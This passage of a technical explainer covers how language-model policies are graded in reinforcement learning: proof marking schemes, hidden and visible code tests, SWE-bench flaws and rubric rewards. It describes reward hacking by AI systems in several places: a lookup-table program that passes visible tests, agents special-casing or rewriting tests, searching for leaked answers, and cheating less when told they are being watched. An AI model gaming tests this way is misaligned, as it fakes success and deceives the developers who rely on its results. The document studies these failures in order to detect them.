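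The lead on ProofBench is modest, given that both scores are uncertain by 3 to 4 points, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. The experiment didn't include a run with the same grader and no schemes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the schemes. The schemes also contained knowledge from a much stronger model, which a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available would have to find elsewhere.

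An experienced evaluator read a sample of the final proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. However, the evaluator compared these proofs with the scores from Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the policy had trained against GPT-OSS-20B.

### A valid proof by another route

Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The reference solution checks the case n = 1 and then shows that if the claim holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². The marking scheme awards 1 point for the case n = 1 and 6 for the second step.

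The policy instead pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to 2n and there are n/2 pairs, so the total is n². This proof contains neither checkpoint, so a grader that follows the scheme literally gives it 0.

A more flexible grader has to judge the pairing argument for itself. The argument has a gap, because the middle number has no partner when n is odd. The repair is easy, since the middle number is n, which is half of a pair's sum. But neither the reference solution nor the scheme mentions a middle number, so the grader has to notice the gap and decide how many points to deduct, just as it would without a reference.

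Ma and colleagues' main prompt describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". It puts mathematical validity first and tells the grader to match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the checkpoint that plays the same logical role. The grader should not take off points for a missing step that the proof's method doesn't need. The grader has to understand both proofs to do this matching. In the example, it has to see that the pairing does the job of the second step.

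The results with different prompts fit this explanation. The error for o3 was 0.96 with the flexible prompt and 1.10 with a strict prompt that penalised any departure from the marking scheme. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the strict prompt reduced the error by about 0.1. Qu and colleagues also found that a strict prompt worked best for GPT-OSS-20B, with an error of 1.21 against 1.43 for the flexible one. Weaker graders apparently lose more accuracy by misjudging unfamiliar arguments than they gain from the freedom to accept them.

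A strict grading prompt has a drawback in training, because it systematically marks down valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. If such a proof earns 2 points and a flawed imitation of the reference solution earns 5, GRPO pushes the policy towards the imitation. Ospanov and colleagues' test can't measure this problem, since all of its flawed proofs started out as the reference solution.

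A marking scheme can allow for other methods in advance. One of Qu and colleagues' geometry schemes has a separate list of checkpoints for each of two methods. Such a scheme covers only the methods its author thought of. Another option is to reward results instead of steps. Ma and colleagues' annotators noticed that schemes written by models usually followed the official solution, while the human-written scheme for one olympiad problem gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by any method.

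RefGrader's milestones work similarly, awarding points for proving an intermediate statement equivalent to one in the reference solution. It also sorts many solutions from an online forum by method and grades each proof against the most similar group. This should help with well-known competition problems, but a new problem has no collection of solutions, and a strong model in training may find a method that nobody has posted. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues point out that being able to solve a problem in its own way doesn't ensure that a grader will give fair partial credit for a different approach.

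Recognising that a proof takes a different route from the reference solution is easier than checking the proof. A training program could therefore leave such proofs out of the group or send them to a stronger grader. Leaving them out gives the policy no credit for original methods, and sending them on works only while a stronger grader exists.

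## Hidden tests for programs

A grader can mark a program by running it on the tests, without knowing what the program is for, whereas to mark a proof it has to follow the argument. The grader usually stops any run that takes too long. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every output matches the expected one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy can see the three tests for the sorting function described earlier. It can then pass them without sorting anything:

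```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (): [], (5, 1, 5): [1, 5, 5]}
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), numbers)
```

This program keeps the three expected outputs in a lookup table and returns any other list unchanged. It fails a hidden test on [2, 9, 4], because the output should be [2, 4, 9], but passes one on [1, 2, 3], because that list is already in order. So the verdict depends on which inputs the test author picked before the program existed.

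Tests for large programs work the same way. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks, consists of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives the project's code and the report, called an issue, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the patch. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the fix that the project's own developers wrote for the same problem.

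### What the author of the tests has decided

A test suite reflects its author's judgement of what a correct program does, and it can be wrong in two ways. If it has poor coverage, it passes some wrong programs, which are false positives. Coverage in this sense differs from "code coverage", the share of a program's lines that the tests run, because tests can run every line of a wrong program without exposing the fault. If the test suite is over-specific, it fails some correct programs because they don't do something that isn't part of the task, and these are false negatives.

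Suppose the task says only "write a function that sorts a list", and one test checks that the original list is unchanged afterwards. A function that rearranges the original list and returns it does what the task asked but fails that test.

Poor test coverage is an old problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes GenProg, an early system that repaired software through a process modelled on evolution. GenProg had to produce a program that sorted a list, but the test checked only that the output was in order. Its program returned an empty list, which is always in order.

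How many tests a suite needs depends on how often the wrong program goes wrong. If it gives a wrong output on a share $p$ of possible inputs, and the author picks $n$ test inputs at random, the suite misses the fault with probability

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a program fails on 2% of inputs, three random tests miss the fault 94% of the time, and 105 tests miss it 12% of the time. The lookup table fails on almost every list of more than a few numbers, so one or two random hidden tests would expose it. A test suite therefore catches blatant cheating much more easily than subtle honest mistakes. Random inputs also won't help if the fault appears only in a special case they almost never include, such as an empty list.

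### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years the standard test of whether models could program. In 2023 a project called EvalPlus gave it 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' scores by as much as 28.9%, so many wrong programs had passed the original tests. In addition, 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

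EvalPlus did the same for another set of short problems, MBPP, raising the average number of tests per problem from 3 to 105. Zhang used both versions in the training experiment described earlier, where the policies lost almost nothing by training on the original tests. In the main run, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the longer suite rejected. Zhang examined all of them and found only 47.6% to be definitely wrong. In most of the other cases the longer suite was at fault, because it rejected correct programs, used inputs that the task had ruled out, or required a convention that the task didn't mention. The added tests therefore improved the suite's coverage but also made it more over-specific.

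The weak suites were easy to find before training. Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each of 250 tasks and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the longer suite. At least one program did so on 77 tasks. The errors during training were systematic, with 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those 77 tasks failing the longer suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about 12% of the groups where the original tests accepted at least one program, every accepted program failed the longer suite, so GRPO gave all of the group's positive advantage to those programs.

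Real software projects are more complicated, and their tests leave more gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. (SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked.) Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, so the last column of the table counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

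| Model writing the patches | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so the rate depends on the model as well as on the tests. A test suite that is good enough for one policy may not be good enough for its successor. The last row is closest to ordinary training because the policy doesn't see the gold patch, but a policy in training usually isn't trying to write a wrong patch.

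The data that developers have already trained on is a better guide to what happens without such an instruction. Rajan used language models to check 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. The models judged 6.9% of them wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. Another model independently reviewed the first set and agreed on most of the wrong fixes. One wrong fix made a website send a cookie to all its subdomains under a setting that was supposed to prevent this.

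If the policy writes wrong patches that pass the tests about as often as in these sets, most of its rewards still go to correct patches. The share going to wrong patches would be higher on tasks that the policy rarely solves.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean that the code is good enough to use. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide which changes their projects adopt, reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and 47 of the original human patches. They didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had adopted all of them. Even after allowing for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches.

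Some of those rejections concerned code style, which tests of behaviour can't measure. In other cases the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to reviewers' comments, so the result is better evidence of how much the tests miss than of what the agents could do.

### Correct programs that fail

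OpenAI looked for the opposite error in the same 500 tasks. It selected 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests required a particular way of writing the solution in 35.5% of the 138, and checked for features that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

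One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations, the notes in a program that say what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by that name. The task description never mentioned the name, so a working fix that called its function something else failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another task, the developers fixed three faults in one change and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

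The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests would be concentrated. If every other task were sound, the rate for the whole set would be about 16%. The maintainers mentioned above found fewer of these errors. They reviewed 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and thought the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. The sample is small, but the two results are compatible. As a policy improves, it solves the tasks with fair tests, so the tasks it still fails are increasingly those with unfair tests.

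OpenAI at first recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too specific or descriptions that left out what the tests required, while others had tests that would accept an incomplete fix. Other engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

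Over-specific tests harm training in different ways, depending on what the policy can do. If the policy never produces the required detail, all its rewards on that task are 0 and it learns nothing. If it sometimes guesses the detail, training rewards the guess as though it were part of solving the problem. The policy may also remember the detail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

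Correct programs can also start to fail when the software that the tests run on changes, regardless of the test author's judgement.

### Tests that models write

Good tests take skilled people a long time to write, so developers increasingly ask language models to write them. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches in the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Some of the faults were mechanical, such as importing a file from the wrong place, but at least one test required the opposite of the software's documented behavior.

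Discarding new tests that fail on the gold patch removes these faults, but some that remain are useless. A language model had judged that some of the remaining tests would block a particular wrong patch. Rajan ran the 42 whose effect could be measured, and 16 (38%) accepted the patch. In a run without the gold-patch check, the judging model reported that it had closed the gaps in 7 of 8 tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

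Rajan's later audits therefore kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong one failed it. For the training set behind the open coding model, this produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. A weak grader can make both checks by running the code, without understanding it, so it can be sure that the test separates those two fixes.

Neither check detects tests that are too specific. A test that requires the function name used in the gold patch accepts the gold patch and rejects the wrong one, but it also rejects every correct patch that uses another name. To find this fault, a developer needs several different correct solutions. Both checks also assume that the gold patch is right. In HumanEval, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong, which suggests that this assumption needs checking too.

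### Why the tests have to stay hidden

The lookup table only works if the policy has access to the tests, so the obvious precaution is to hide them. Several experiments have measured how often models exploit tests they can see.

Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit a file of tests with the expected outputs, but the researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. In nine problems the tests were wrong or too specific, for example because they accepted only one of several valid outputs. The table shows the share of the agents' programs that special-cased the visible tests, meaning they checked for the test inputs and returned stored answers. It also shows the share that used a heuristic, a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all.

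| Agent | Special-casing, 145 sound problems | Heuristic, 145 sound problems | Special-casing, 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

Special-casing was rare on sound problems and common on flawed ones, although the last column covers only two to four programs per agent. When the tests accept only one arbitrary output out of several valid ones, a correct program that gives a different output fails, and a lookup table may be the only way to pass. Training a policy on such problems with visible tests would teach it to cheat.

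*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the task description and told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks. On a different set, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero. That result is nearly guaranteed, since a model that can't see the tests is unlikely to produce the wrong answers they expect. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. Visible tests help honest programmers by showing them what the description left out and whether their program works.

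Giving models read-only access to the tests restored the honest scores and prevented test editing, but it didn't stop special-casing. A common compromise is to show the policy some tests and hide the rest, as Gabor and colleagues did.

The hidden tests then have to differ enough from the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features as a real user would. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with program size. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs of over 25,000 lines. Weaker models had larger gaps on average.

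Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but that label is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that was just a table of stored answers to the tests, but the gap would also include a program whose features were all built honestly and failed to work together. The distinction matters less for training, because a grader that ran only the visible tests would have given both programs full marks.

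### How cheating gets in through earlier training

Models also differ in how readily they cheat, partly because of what they learned earlier. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy could change both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. A separate rule, hidden from the policy, checked whether it had really solved the puzzle.

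Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, either by rewriting the test so that it always passed or by changing the problem. The researchers then had the models that did not cheat imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, so the training data included solutions in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2% of the total. With this added stage, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on 80% to 90% of their attempts. Removing the cheating solutions before the imitation stage kept cheating by Qwen2.5-7B near zero and led to the best performance on the real task.

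The habit of special-casing carried over to other problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and used a language model, gpt-5-nano, to identify special-casing among the programs that passed them. The share rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gpt-5-nano's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81), so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is far too large to come from grading errors alone.

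### What hidden tests catch and miss

Khalifa and colleagues stress that failing a hidden test isn't proof of cheating. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, 14 programs passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden one. Seven of these special-cased the tests and three used heuristics. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. The distinction doesn't affect the reward in training, since all 14 programs are wrong and should get no reward, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the policy has learned to cheat.

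On the sound problems, the hidden tests caught every program that special-cased the visible ones. They caught heuristics less reliably, and three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test. For instance, a program that always answers 0 for large inputs will pass if 0 is the right answer in most of the tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so any such bias in the suite affected both, and keeping some tests secret did not improve their coverage.

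A language model can look for cheating by reading the program, and this doesn't seem to require a strong model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on the sound problems, although they were judging programs written by the stronger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is one of the clearer cases of a weaker model grading stronger ones accurately. A judge can recognise a table of stored answers without being able to solve the problem. But the whole collection contained only 12 examples of cheating, too few to establish that error rates are low.

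The judges did worse on the flawed problems, where each missed at least two cases. They saw the problem and the program but not the tests, so a program written to satisfy a wrong test looked like an honest mistake. Cheating is also harder to spot in larger programs. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

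### Answers that the policy can find

Neither hidden tests nor a judge reading the code can detect that a policy copied a correct solution. The copy passes however thorough the tests are, and the code contains nothing suspicious. The policy earns the full reward, so training makes it more likely to look for a solution to copy next time.

Some answers reach the policy through its training data, because many programming tasks and their solutions come from projects on public websites that also supply training text. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identifying number. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was supposed to write wrong patches without having seen the gold patch, but 31% of its passing patches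 were the gold patch. It may have memorized them, or it may have found them independently, since the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one when a fix is only a line or two long.

Other answers are in the policy's working environment, the copy of the project in which it reads files and runs commands. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers collected environments from many sources. They audited the environments beforehand but found many of the faults only during the run, by reading what the policies did. In one public environment, the correct fix was still in the project's recorded history, and another included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. In total, the developers made 305 repairs to 114 collections of environments, though not all the repairs concerned leaks.

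A policy trained in environments that leak answers may learn to look for them in other environments too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, put leading coding models in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly all of them still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in leaky training environments, and *Avalon-M1* confirms that such environments exist. But Gui's experiment measured only how the models behaved after training, so it can't show where they learned to search.

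*Avalon-M1* treats the leaks as a safety problem as well as a waste of training. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

Recent models cheat less when researchers test them for it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes trap tasks that each have an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model.

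These figures may make the models look better than they are. On one of the trap tasks where Fable 5.2 still cheated, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task, about as readily as Opus 5.5 does by peralice's estimate. The tests were small and peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a developer can't rely on trap tasks alone to find out whether a policy is exploiting its tests, and also has to inspect the programs it writes in training.

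## Rubrics: one judgement split into many small checks

A test suite can't check medical advice, and a reply to a worried patient has no single correct form for a grader to compare it with. For prompts like these, developers write a rubric for each one. The marking schemes for proofs are rubrics too, but their checkpoints require the grader to follow an argument, while most criteria for everyday questions only require the grader to find something in a text.

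### Adding up the verdicts

Suppose a user asks, "I'm on warfarin and I've sprained my ankle. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking either ibuprofen or aspirin with it raises the risk of bleeding. The policy advises against ibuprofen and tells the user to rest the ankle, but its last line suggests aspirin instead.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's verdict | Correct verdict |
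|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Says to rest the ankle and keep it raised | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | Not met | Met |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the weights of the desirable criteria that the response meets to the weights of the faults it avoids, and divide by the total weight:

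$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The grader's verdicts give a reward of (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. But 6 of those points are wrong: the grader gave 2 for advice to keep the ankle raised, which the reply never included, and 4 because the grader overlooked the aspirin. The correct reward is 5/14, or 0.36.

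The formula used earlier for the chest-pain rubric, which subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights only, would give 0.7 for the grader's verdicts and 0.1 for the correct ones. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because for any one prompt each score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and both the multiple and the constant cancel when GRPO compares the responses in a group.

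A weighted sum can also rank responses badly even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. A reply that says only "ask your pharmacist" meets none of the criteria but avoids the fault, so it earns 4/14. The reply that recommends aspirin earns 5/14, so GRPO would favour it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, address this by marking some criteria as essential and giving no reward to a response that fails any of them.

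### What a small check asks of the grader

To give the warfarin reply an overall mark, a grader would have to know how the drugs interact, work out what a good reply should contain, and weigh one dangerous suggestion against several sensible ones. The rubric writer has already done this, so the grader only has to check whether the reply recommends aspirin.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic because the grader decides "whether" instead of "how much". A yes-or-no verdict is also easier to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses only yes-or-no labels for its 2,458 human-marked checks of research and coding agents, because graded scores would need far more subjective calibration.

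The grader still needs medical knowledge when a criterion leaves a fact open, like the unspecified safe dose mentioned earlier. Criteria like "contains no medically incorrect statements" are the most demanding, because the grader must check every claim without a reference. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from a collection of medical rubrics and found that these made up 3.6% of the weight. Almost half the weight went to criteria that require a specific assertion, for example that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy. A grader can find that statement in a reply without knowing whether it is true.

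Criteria about tone or overall quality are difficult for a different reason, since even experts may disagree about whether a reply meets them.

### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish the method. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had GPT-4o and o3-mini turn each answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. One criterion required the reply to recommend about 150 units, so the grader did not need to know why 780 would be unsafe.

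Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, probably the more capable model, as the grader. They tried two ways of using a rubric. In the first, the grader judged each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the response one mark from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Compared with a policy trained on the same grader's marks without a rubric, the policy trained this way made relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

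The best result came from telling the grader what to look for rather than from splitting up the verdict. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both training and the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit that grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reliable, since a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

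In a second experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
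| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

The model's rubrics were as good as those written by people when it had the reference answers, and lost 3.9 points when it didn't. A rubric is therefore partly a way of passing on what the reference answer contains. But the 32.0% reached without reference answers was still about 8 points better than the result of grading without a rubric, so a list of criteria helps even when no expert has contributed to it. It was also about as good as the result of giving the grader the reference answer directly.

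The size of the model that wrote the rubrics made little difference. Without reference answers, rubrics by Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%.

Two refinements to the rubric also failed to improve results. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which faults will matter. The wording may also have confused the grader. The researchers say pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation", but their instructions told the model writing the rubric to begin many of them with "Does not mention", which describes a fault.

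Rubrics helped most with the smallest grader. With a Qwen grader of 7 billion parameters, the same size as the policy, training on rubrics instead of overall marks raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was only 0.1 points with a 14-billion grader and 0.8 with a 32-billion one. This uneven pattern suggests a good deal of noise. Because these gains are relative to a policy trained on overall marks, not to the untrained model, they don't contradict the earlier result, in which a policy trained on rubric grades from Qwen3 8B finished below its untrained baseline on hard medical tasks.

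### A less accurate grader that trains a better policy

Checklists also work for ordinary instructions, where the criteria come from the request itself. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B write checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request. The larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and a short program checked items that could be settled exactly, such as whether a certain word appears. Direct preference optimisation then trained the smaller model to favour the response with the higher weighted average score.

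The researchers compared the checklist grader with two reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. RewardBench measures how often a grader picks the better response. The last three columns show the policy's scores after training.

| Grader | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench, reasoning | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
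| No training | – | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklist | 80.7 | 88.5 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without checklist | – | – | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 89.9 | 98.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 76.8 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |

The Skywork model was better at picking the preferred response, but the policy trained with the checklist grader scored higher on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Without a checklist, the same 72-billion-parameter grader made the policy worse on all three tests, so the gain came from the checklist, not the grader's size.

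Individual scores help show why accuracy is a poor guide here. When a user asked for a sentence containing "dense", Skywork gave 33.1 to one correct sentence and 8.0 to another. The policy would have learned from this difference, although both responses did what the user wanted. The checklist grader gave both about 97. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, the 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the fragments 0.

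The finding has limits. Skywork won easily on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and InFoBench itself scores responses with lists of yes-or-no questions, which favours a policy trained on them. Both graders in the comparison with and without checklists were also ten times the size of the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues also saw some reward hacking, in which the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. They stopped this by adding one general criterion to every checklist that required a direct answer without padding.

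### How often graders misjudge a single criterion

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately graders judge a single criterion. They took instructions and human-written or human-checked criteria from existing tests, had open models respond, and asked graders whether each response met one particular criterion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that a grader marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet, so guessing gives 50%.

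| Grader | Easy criteria | Hard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

On the hard criteria, GPT-4o has a Youden's index of only 0.12. These figures overstate how badly graders do in training, because the researchers discarded every criterion on which four strong models initially agreed, so even the easy criteria are ones those models disputed. The labels are also imperfect, since they come from language models and matched people's verdicts on 85% of a sample. Because o3 was one of the two models that settled the hard cases, its own score is too high.

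Graders did better when they judged one criterion at a time. With reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, uses a separate request for each criterion to prevent halo effects, in which the grader's impression of one quality affects its verdict on another. This requires many more requests. The gain may be smaller on ordinary criteria, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that judging one at a time changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

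Some of the criteria graders found hardest were whether a response stays on topic, keeps to an assigned role, and has the right format. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with fixed rules. Yu and colleagues do something similar when training a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time on a clock, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program then compares it with the correct one. The language model is not shown the correct value, because it might report that value instead of the one in the response. Trained with these rewards, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 tests than when trained with rewards for the final answer alone.

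A simple grader may be enough to check individual criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves a language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of it to estimate the probability that a response meets a criterion. A grader that wrote out its verdicts took 10.7 times as long and produced a lower-scoring policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with Qwen3-32B as the grader did about as well as those trained with Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results are more about efficiency than about weak graders, but they suggest that beyond a certain level a more capable grader adds little.

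### What a policy learns from a lenient grader

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked these mistakes during training. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions. A panel of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

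Before training, the researchers compared possible graders with the panel's majority verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts on which each of five of these graders disagreed with the majority.

| Grader | Wrongly credits, medical | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly refuses, medical | Wrongly refuses, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
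| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader in the table wrongly credited more criteria than it wrongly refused. Size is again a poor guide to how well a model grades, as GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

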